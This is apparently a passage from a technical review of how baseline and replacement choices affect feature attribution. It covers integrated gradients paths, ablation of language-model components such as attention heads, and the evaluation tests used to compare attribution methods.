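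Spectral Integrated Gradients adds the coarse structure of an image before its details. It takes the difference between the input and the baseline and uses singular value decomposition to split each color channel into simple patterns ranked by size. The largest pattern appears during the first 40 percent of the path, a pattern half as large between 30 and 70 percent, and the smallest ones during the last 40 percent. If all patterns appeared at the same rate, the path would be the usual straight line.

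The experiment compared three paths using three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. The score is the restoration score minus the removal score, so higher is better.

| Path | Zero | Mean color | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The spectral path was the least sensitive to the baseline by this score. But its advantage over a straight line was 0.189 with a zero baseline and only 0.010 with a blurred one. One plausible reason is that the spectral path from black soon reaches a coarse version of the photograph, much like the blurred baseline.

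The main benchmark in the same study uses a zero baseline for both methods. Of the three baselines, zero is the best for the spectral path and the worst for the straight one. If each path uses its best baseline, the advantage is 0.042. The baseline still matters despite the small range, because it changes the total that the attributions explain, while the score depends on how the pixels rank.

### Building the baseline and path together

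*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) constructs the path first and uses its endpoint as the baseline. The method picks a reference image from another class, then repeatedly changes the input to bring the network's internal activations closer to those for the reference. These steps form the path, and the last image, a kind of counterfactual, becomes the baseline. Integrating the gradients along the path from the baseline back to the input gives the attributions.

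Zhuo and Ge tested the new baseline and the new path on maps of defects in silicon wafers. With a straight path, overlap with regions marked by experts rose from 0.732 for a black baseline to 0.845 for the new one. Adding the new path raised it to 0.849. The same three setups scored 0.829, 0.842 and 0.898 on a test that inserts the highest-ranked pixels first. The new baseline produced most of the improvement in overlap, and the new path produced most of the improvement on the insertion test. They could not test the new path with other baselines because it always creates its own.

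### Drawing baselines from the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but draws baselines from random points along it and averages the resulting attributions. Changing the baselines also changes the attributions' total, which becomes the model's output for the input minus its average output over the sampled baselines, as in expected gradients.

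The average requires no random sampling. A slope at position α counts only for baselines that lie before α, and with uniform sampling a share α of them do. The method can therefore weight each slope by α and integrate once, at the same cost as integrated gradients:

PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For x₁ × x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this gives each feature an attribution of ⅓ instead of ½. Unlike a change of path, it also affects attributions for additive models. For the additive model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ from (0, 0) to (3, 1), x₁ still receives 3, but x₂ receives ½ instead of 1.

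Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the slopes contain independent random noise, uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. In their simulations, the variance ratio was 0.336 for the linear function x₁ + x₂ + x₃. But for a linear function, the method also halves the attributions. Their standard deviation falls only to 58 percent of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15 percent relative to the attributions.

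Giving less weight to the start of the line can also bring back the saturation problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve. For the earlier saturating function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients gives x an attribution of 0.25 instead of 1, because the function rises only in the first half of the line.

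## Baselines for internal activations of language models

Attribution can also divide a language model's output among the model's internal parts instead of the words of its prompt. Researchers do this to find out which parts carry out a task. To measure a part's contribution, they have to replace its output with something else, so they must again choose what should stand for "missing".

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which contains many neurons, processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP block add their results to these lists. The activations of a head or neuron are the values it produces for a particular prompt.

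A common test case is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". To test an attention head's role, researchers run the model normally up to that head, replace the head's activation, and then run the later layers with the replacement in place.

### Five replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's activation on the prompt x, f(x) the model's output, and f(x; a) its output when the value a replaces that activation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measure a component's importance by the average loss L(f(x; a), f(x)), which is zero if the replacement leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The five main kinds of ablation differ only in the value of a.

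| Ablation | Replacement value a | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | 𝔼[A(X)] | What if it always added its average? |
| Resample | A(X′), for a random prompt X′ | What if its activation came from an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a changed version of x | What if its activation came from the same prompt with a key detail changed? |
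| Optimal | the constant a that minimizes 𝔼[L(f(X; a), f(X))] | How well could the model do with this component stuck at one value? |

Zero represents absence more literally for a component's output than for a pixel in an image. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a constant, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. But the later layers learned to work with the component in place. If a head adds about 5 to some number on every prompt, those layers may depend on the 5, and zero would then be an unusual value rather than a neutral one.

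An example shows how much the replacement matters. Suppose a component's activation is 2 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the changed version of each prompt switches the activation to the other value. The table gives the average squared change in output for two models, one that outputs the activation a and one that outputs (a − 4)².

| Ablation | Output a | Output (a − 4)² |
|---|---|---|
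| Zero | 20 | 144 |
| Mean | 4 | 16 |
| Resample | 8 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 16 | 0 |
| Optimal | 4 | 0 |

The second model outputs 4 whether the activation is 2 or 6, so it doesn't use the difference between them. Mean ablation still makes the component look important, because it sets the activation to 4, a value that never occurs on real prompts and that makes the output 0. This is another example of the Jensen gap, here inside the network. The best constant is either 2 or 6, because neither changes the output. In the first model, the best constant is the mean, which Li and Janson note is the case whenever the output is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error.

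### A separate mean for each token position

Activations often depend on a token's position in the prompt, so many researchers compute a separate mean for each position j, μⱼ = 𝔼[Aⱼ(X)]. This is a mean conditioned on position.

Suppose every prompt has ten tokens, and a head's activation is 8 at the last token and 0 at the others. The mean over all positions is 0.8, a value the head never produces. The position means are 8 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, so replacing the head's activations with them changes nothing. This result correctly shows that the head contributes nothing specific to a particular prompt, but it is misleading about whether the task needs the head at all, because the ablation keeps everything the prompts have in common.

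Position means are also unreliable when prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation and still contains the information the ablation should remove. Li and Janson therefore use one shared mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of how models do arithmetic with symbols, words and code, instead counts positions backward from the final token before averaging.

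Even when positions are aligned across prompts, the mean activation at a position can be a value that the model never produces. If a head's activation at the last token is 2 on half the prompts and 6 on the others, its mean is 4.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson introduced the loss-minimizing constant to separate two ways a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, making the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaving it in an incoherent state.

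Removing a component's information can increase a model's loss much less than replacing it with misleading information. For example, suppose a model has to tell two inputs apart using a single component. Without the component's information, it can do no better than giving each answer a probability of 50 percent, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead has its activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

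Optimal ablation never has a higher loss than zero, mean or resample ablation:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component's activation is a on every prompt.
2. Zero ablation has a loss of g(0), and mean ablation has a loss of g at the mean.
3. Resampling draws a without regard to the prompt, so its loss is an average of g over the draws.
4. None of these can be below the minimum of g, which is the loss of optimal ablation.

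The argument doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because an activation from a similar prompt can carry useful information about the original prompt. In practice, there is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The comparison of methods covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Counterfactual ablation replaced the names in each prompt with other names chosen at random.

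| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation's low losses in the last row follow largely from its definition, so they don't show that it ranks components correctly. But their size does show that, for a typical component, the choice of replacement rather than the missing information caused two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. The correlation with counterfactual ablation is more independent evidence, but it supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation itself ranks components well.

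Li and Janson also searched for circuits, small subnetworks that can do a task while ablation disables everything else. For circuits with 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32 percent lower than counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than mean ablation and 88 percent lower than resampling. They acknowledge that well-chosen constants may trigger mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. A low loss then shows that the circuit can do the task, but not that the intact model does it that way.

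The replacement also affects where researchers locate a fact in the network. Li and Janson hid the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored the activations of a few layers at a time. Earlier work had hidden the subject by adding random noise, which leaves traces of it behind. With noise, restoring any five neighboring attention layers of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered at most 20.2 percent of the lost probability of the right answer. With an optimal constant in place of noise, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent, while restoring layers that probably matter little recovered less than it did with noise.

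### How often zero and the mean agree

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to grammar in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they picked the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then ablated these units and measured how much less often the model preferred the correct sentence.

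The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation were almost perfectly correlated in five models (0.988 to 0.999), but less so in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 XL (0.541). Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute this difference to the mean activations. In those five models, the mean is within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two ablations insert nearly the same number. In GPT-2 XL, the mean is often well away from zero.

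The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The study also uses a single number as its "mean", averaged over all units in all layers. If one unit's activation were always 10 and another's always −10, their shared mean would be zero, a value neither unit ever takes. The results don't show what would happen if each unit received its own mean.

The choice of baseline also affected the comparison with random units. Under zero ablation, accuracy fell by 7.6 points for the selected units and 1.7 for random ones. Under mean ablation, it fell by 7.9 and 5.8 points, so a much smaller difference can be attributed to grammar. Most of the change probably comes from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, because the two ablations give nearly identical results in the other models.

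Li and Subramani (2026) provide a better test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, because they gave each component its own mean at each token position. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and tested whether removing a task's circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Their main experiments replaced activations with zeros, which they call an arbitrary value for the model, so they repeated the experiments with means over altered prompts.

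| Circuits made of | Correlation of accuracy drops | Extra harm to own task, zero | Extra harm to own task, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.97 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Individual neurons | 0.86 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The table covers circuits from one of the two attribution methods. Under both zero and mean ablation, circuits of neurons were specific to a task and circuits of whole components were not, though some individual results differed between the two ablations. With the other attribution method, removing the neuron circuits of Llama-3.2-3B Instruct lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did. The difference was 49 percent of the original accuracy under zero ablation and 36 percent under mean ablation.

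Baselines that give similar results for whole circuits can still give different results for single heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup components in GPT-2 small, scored rankings made by ablating one head at a time. The score was 0.603 with a zero baseline, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with a mean baseline.

### Integrated gradients between two activation states

Ablating components one by one requires a separate run of the model for each. Integrated gradients can score them all together, with a paired prompt as the baseline. For the prompt about Mary and John, the pair could be the same sentence with "John gave the apple to" at the end, which makes "Mary" the right answer. Let f be the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary". If x is the original prompt and x′ is its pair, the attribution of component A is

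(A(x) − A(x′)) × (average slope of f with respect to A between x′ and x)

If a head's activation is 3 on the original input and −1 on the paired input, and the average slope is 0.5, the head's attribution is (3 − (−1)) × 0.5 = 2. With a baseline of zero and the same average slope, it would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

One way to move between the prompts is to move a layer's activations in a straight line from A(x′) to A(x), so the attributions within that layer satisfy completeness. Another is to interpolate between the two prompts' input embeddings and let the activations follow. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) and Li and Subramani use this second way, which scores every layer in the same pass but loses completeness. Suppose the input moves from 0 to 1, the activation is the square of the input, and the output is the square of the activation. The output rises by 1, so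 completeness requires an attribution of 1. Moving the activation evenly gives an average slope of 1 and an attribution of 1, but moving the input evenly gives ⅔ for both.

When attributions pass through several layers, a paired prompt has an advantage over the mean because its activations all come from one real run, so they are always consistent with one another. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between layers, points out that a layer's mean activation usually differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's mean activation. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer applies a ReLU. The next activation is then 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5, but the ReLU of the earlier mean is 0. A baseline of zero can also be inconsistent across layers, because some functions don't map zero to zero. Apollo Research had found no principled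 way to choose between zero and the mean.

The drawback is that components with the same activation on both prompts get no credit. A head that recognizes that the sentence needs a name would score zero. This may explain why, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), circuits easily scored well when activations from other prompts replaced the missing parts, but were unsatisfying on inspection. Mean ablation gave more complete circuits.

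### When the replacement changes which method wins

Arora and colleagues tested attribution methods by keeping the components that each method ranked highest and replacing the others with their activations from a paired prompt. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a ranking by gradually mixing the two sets of activations and adjusting the scores to preserve the original answer. It ranked first on a public benchmark for finding circuits, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. The stronger alternatives included expected gradients, which here used random points between each prompt and its pair, and AttnLRP, which passes credit backward through the network using modified gradient rules.

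They then repeated the experiments using zeros as the replacement. Matryoshka Attribution still did well, but the gradient methods that had been strong with paired prompts did much worse, and AttnLRP clearly beat expected gradients. A benchmark that uses only one kind of replacement can therefore favor methods that work well with that kind.

The choice of replacement also changes what a score means. Replacing every component's activation with the one from the paired prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer, so its accuracy is about 0 percent. Setting every activation to zero removes the information about both answers, so the model ranks the right one higher about half the time. Arora and colleagues had to rescale one of their measures to account for this difference.

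An attribution can also use one baseline while the test uses another. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch in a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.218 for agreement with the effects of counterfactual replacement, where 1 is perfect. With a matching counterfactual baseline, agreement rose to 0.638. For a simpler method that uses a single gradient, it rose from 0.279 to 0.813. Both methods were good at finding the 20 most important connections even with the wrong baseline, so the mismatch distorted the estimated sizes of the effects much more than the list of top connections.

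## How baseline choices are tested

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large trained network, so researchers judge baselines indirectly. Most tests remove features and measure how the output changes. Removing a feature means replacing its value, and the replacement is itself a baseline, so the test can favor attributions computed with that same baseline.

### Removing the top-ranked features

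A removal test, also called a deletion test or pixel flipping, checks whether the features with the highest attributions matter to the network:

1. Rank the features from highest to lowest attribution.
2. Replace the top k features with a placeholder value and run the network on the result.
3. Repeat with larger values of k, and plot the network's score for the class.
4. Measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the score fell faster, which *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes as greater success at finding the relevant features.

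An insertion test works in reverse. It starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a larger area is better.

The area under the curve can hide differences in the curve's shape. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the score fell fastest at first with integrated gradients, but the curve then flattened. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small changes make a network misclassify an object that is still visible.

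Another test, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of features instead of following a ranking. For each group S, it compares the drop in output with the sum of the group's attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the definition, where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and x∖S is the input with the features in S set to their baseline values:

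Corr( f(x) − f(x∖S), Σⱼ∈S φⱼ )

### The replacement value is another baseline

For a linear model, it is easy to show how the replacement value affects the result:

1. With baseline x′, integrated gradients gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
2. Replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).
3. If rᵢ = x′ᵢ for every feature, these two numbers are equal. The attributions then rank the features by exactly the drop that the test measures, so no other ranking can score better. The faithfulness correlation is also a perfect 1.

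Suppose a model adds the values of two pixels, 0.9 and 0.6, to give an output of 1.5. The first pixel lies in a bright area, so blurring lowers it only to 0.8. The second lies in a dark area, so blurring lowers it to 0.2. A black baseline gives attributions of 0.9 and 0.6, while a blurred baseline gives 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the output after removing the top-ranked pixel.

| Baseline for the attributions | Top-ranked pixel | Output after replacing it with black | Output after blurring it |
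|---|---|---|---|
| Black | First | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Blurred | Second | 0.9 | 1.1 |

When a test removes input features by replacing them with other values, the baseline that matches the replacement scores best. For nonlinear networks this is only a tendency, but it can still change the result. *Back to the Baseline* argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the replacement.

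A test may not be neutral even when its replacement color doesn't exactly match a baseline. Kavak and Wachinger chose the dataset's average color as their replacement to avoid matching their black baseline. But on their scale from −1 to 1, the average ImageNet color is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue, close to the center of their noise baselines.

Some replacements hide very little from the network. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of coloring over segments of an image. Filling each segment with its own average color hid less than any single fixed color did. It hid even less as the number of segments increased, because small segments are already nearly uniform in color.

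The score can also drop because the altered image is unlike the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random ranking to its removal tests and concluded that both unfamiliar inputs and lost information lower the score. A random ranking is therefore a useful control, because it shows how much the score falls when the attributions are not used.

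Some networks can process an input with regions missing, so the removal test doesn't always need a replacement value. *READ* (2026), which presents a method for explaining video networks, runs the test in two ways. One fills the removed regions with the clip's average, and the other drops them from the sequence the network processes. If a baseline does well in both, its success is less likely to depend on the fill value.

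### An early comparison on 1,000 photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, published in the online journal Distill in 2020, tested several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. The baselines included blurred copies of the images, uniform noise, Gaussian noise and training images. The experiment removed the top-ranked pixels in two ways, by replacing them with a mean value and by blurring them heavily.

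Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring, as the linear example would suggest. The article leaves for future work whether the uniform noise baseline would also do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

A second version of the test removed a box around the center of each attribution map. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map, probably because objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so even a random map often puts the box over the object.

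The experiment used 500 samples for every method. This favors constant baselines, which need fewer samples for accurate attributions than baselines drawn from a distribution.

### Removing features and retraining

Retraining addresses the problem of strange inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Hooker and colleagues, ROAR (remove and retrain), which masks the top-ranked features throughout the dataset and trains a new network on the masked data. If the ranking is good, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained with randomly chosen features masked. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked features, much like the particle-physics comparison described earlier.

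The replacement value matters less when a new network is trained on the altered data, because that network can learn that the value means "missing". But the new network may use different features from the original one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. An accurate attribution gives that feature all the credit. After the feature is removed, a new model can use the other one and do almost as well, so the test makes the accurate attribution look wrong.

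Masking can also leave clues. If the mask covers a bird exactly, the mask is shaped like a bird, and the new network can learn to recognize that shape. The test also takes a lot of computation, because comparing six baselines at five levels of removal requires 30 rounds of training, plus more for the random controls.

### Maps that look wrong but are correct

Comparing an attribution map with a region marked by a person requires no replacement value. As in the medical studies described earlier, this comparison measures plausibility, but a plausible map can still misrepresent the network.

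The Distill article shows this with the digit images described earlier, in which the brightness of a corner patch encodes the digit. On a scale from 0 to 255, the patch's brightness is 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so every 3 has a patch of brightness 85. A network trained on these images was more than 99 percent accurate.

The article compares two maps for this network, which relies heavily on the corner. One map comes from expected gradients and highlights the corner. The other comes from an edge detector with some smoothing and outlines the digit. The outline looks like the better explanation to a person, and it would also overlap more with a hand-drawn region around the digit, even though the edge detector never uses the network.

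### Randomizing the weights

Sarpong and Commey also describe two checks by Adebayo and colleagues. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. In both cases the attributions should change substantially. The edge detector above would fail, because it produces the same map for every network.

These checks are better at rejecting methods than at choosing baselines. Integrated gradients passed both in published tests, but many baselines could pass while giving different explanations. The baseline can also affect the result directly. In the GANMEX experiment, a zero baseline left the digit visible even after the weights were randomized.

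A correct attribution method can appear to fail when it produces similar maps for an accurate network and for one with random weights. The Distill article gives an example in which noise is scattered across each digit image and the brightness of the noise encodes the answer. Expected gradients produces similar maps for the two networks, but the accurate network's map is right because that network uses the scattered pixels.

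A related check changes the class instead of the weights. Kavak and Wachinger compared each map with the map for another class chosen at random, and counted lower similarity as better. This check can penalize a correct map if the two classes share evidence, as two dog breeds might.

### Problems with a known answer

Researchers can also build a problem where they know which inputs the model should rely on. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe a test that plants certain words as shortcuts, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. The confirmation matters because a network may ignore a planted word.

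A network does not always learn the known rule behind its data. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve physics equations and another network to explain them by estimating Shapley values. One equation describes a pattern that moves at constant speed, so the value at any point depends only on the place the pattern came from. The explanations correctly gave credit to that place, but gave even more to the point itself. Stiller and colleagues traced this to connections in the network being explained that pass the input at each point directly to the output. A test that judged the explanations against the equation would have counted the extra credit as an error, although it reflected a real property of the network.

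Even when the model is known, the correct attributions depend on the baseline. For the earlier model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ at the input (3, 1), x₁ should receive 3 with the baseline (0, 0) and 4 with the baseline (1, 0). Researchers can use a planted feature to test whether a method identifies what the model uses, but not to choose between these two values.

### Judgments by users

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether the choice of baseline matters to people who use explanations. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk and reported their confidence. Most reviews included a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and participants rated the chart as clear or confusing. The study compared eight ways of representing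 missing features and kept the rest of the screen the same.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that participants were more likely to rate the explanation as clear than the average explanation, or more likely to report higher confidence than with no explanation. If half of all explanations were rated clear, an odds ratio of 1.52 would correspond to about 60 percent rated clear, and 0.57 to about 36 percent.

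| Missing features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Drawn together from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Drawn independently from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional draws | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
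| Generated counterfactuals | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases with selected model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score, but participants found its explanations the most confusing. Drawing each missing feature independently gave the clearest explanations, even though it produces more unrealistic combinations of values than drawing the missing features together. The difference in clarity between these two methods is small enough to be chance, but the difference between independent drawing and the zero baseline is not.

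None of the eight versions reliably made participants' decisions more accurate. Mean baselines, conditional draws and counterfactuals did make participants more confident, which according to the study is a warning that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a model. Testing whether an explanation is clear therefore does not replace testing whether it is correct. The models explained were logistic regression and decision trees for tabular data, so the results may not apply to image networks.

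### Twelve baselines on two networks

Myana and colleagues compared twelve baselines on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101. The table shows six of them. The overlap score measures agreement with an outline of the object. Higher is better for both scores.

| Baseline | Insertion, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.591 | 0.489 | 0.132 | 0.162 |
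| Ones | 0.587 | 0.492 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Mean of each color channel | 0.591 | 0.490 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.457 | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.478 | 0.097 | 0.154 |

The constant baselines gave similar scores on both networks, but the effects of the other baselines depended on the network. Uniform noise raised the insertion score on EVA-02 and lowered it on ResNet101. Gaussian noise cut the overlap on EVA-02 by three-quarters but hardly changed it on ResNet101. A random constant color had little effect on these scores, but it made the ResNet101 maps more than 100 times as sensitive to small changes in the image.

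The experiment used only Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, the paper's new method. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps and divides each change in output among the pixels, giving larger shares to those with steeper slopes. It does not multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline can still receive credit. The close agreement between constant colors is therefore only weak evidence that they would agree under ordinary integrated gradients, where this multiplication causes the blind spot.

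Using the same baseline for every method can still favor one of them. In the earlier test of Spectral Integrated Gradients, the new path's lead over a straight line almost disappeared when both used a blurred baseline instead of a zero baseline. This weakens Myana and colleagues' other argument, that their comparisons with other methods hold because every method used the same baseline.

### The same score for unrelated explanations

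Stiller and colleagues compared a zero baseline with the average value of each input on two physics problems. Their faithfulness score measures how well the attributions of a group of regions predict the change in output when only that group keeps its original values and the other regions are set to the baseline. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the scores for integrated gradients with 1,024 regions and the correlation between precise estimates of the Shapley values under the two baselines.

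| Problem | Score with zero | Score with mean | Correlation between the two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow through a porous material | 0.951 | 0.987 | −0.24 |
| Diffusion and sorption | 0.999 | 1.000 | −0.02 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline has no meaningful effect on faithfulness. For their method, the faithfulness scores differed somewhat more on the second problem, at 0.994 with a zero baseline and 0.915 with the mean. Yet the two baselines gave essentially unrelated explanations. In the fluid problem, zero makes a region impermeable, so most of the credit goes to the regions that control the flow into the chosen point. With the mean baseline, fluid can pass everywhere and the whole field contributes.

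Both explanations can score well because the test fills in missing regions with the baseline of whichever explanation it is scoring. In the two-feature model, x₁ and x₂ receive 3 and 1 with the baseline (0, 0), and −5 and 1 with (−2, 0). Both sets of attributions exactly predict the effect of removing any group of features, so both score a perfect 1, even though x₁ raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second.

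Averaging can also hide differences. Uniform noise raised the insertion score by 4.5 percent on EVA-02 and lowered it by 7 percent on ResNet101, but the average over the two networks fell by less than 1 percent. The same can happen when averaging over individual cases. In the digit and house price examples described earlier, average importance barely changed, but the top feature often did. A person reviewing a single case sees that change, so users can respond differently to baselines with almost equal average scores.

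### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same amount of computation for each baseline. For example, a budget of 5,000 gradient evaluations allows 50 noise baselines with 100 steps each. A black baseline may need only a few hundred evaluations, so it also helps to show how each score changes with the budget. Otherwise, an advantage from averaging can look like an advantage of the baseline itself.

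The test should also use several replacement values. A full comparison of black, blurred and noise baselines would remove pixels in all three ways for each baseline and report all nine results. If the blurred baseline scores best only when the test blurs pixels, the result reflects the test more than the baseline. Using several kinds of test also helps. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

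The values used to replace features in a test should fit the question the explanation is meant to answer. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know how their application differed from successful ones, the test should replace the top-ranked features with values from successful applications and check whether the decision changes. Setting those features to zero would test a different comparison.

Finally, a study should report results for individual cases as well as the average score. It can report how often changing the baseline changes a case's top feature or reverses the sign of an attribution. For the loan applicant, a reversed sign could turn a reason for rejection into a point in the application's favor.
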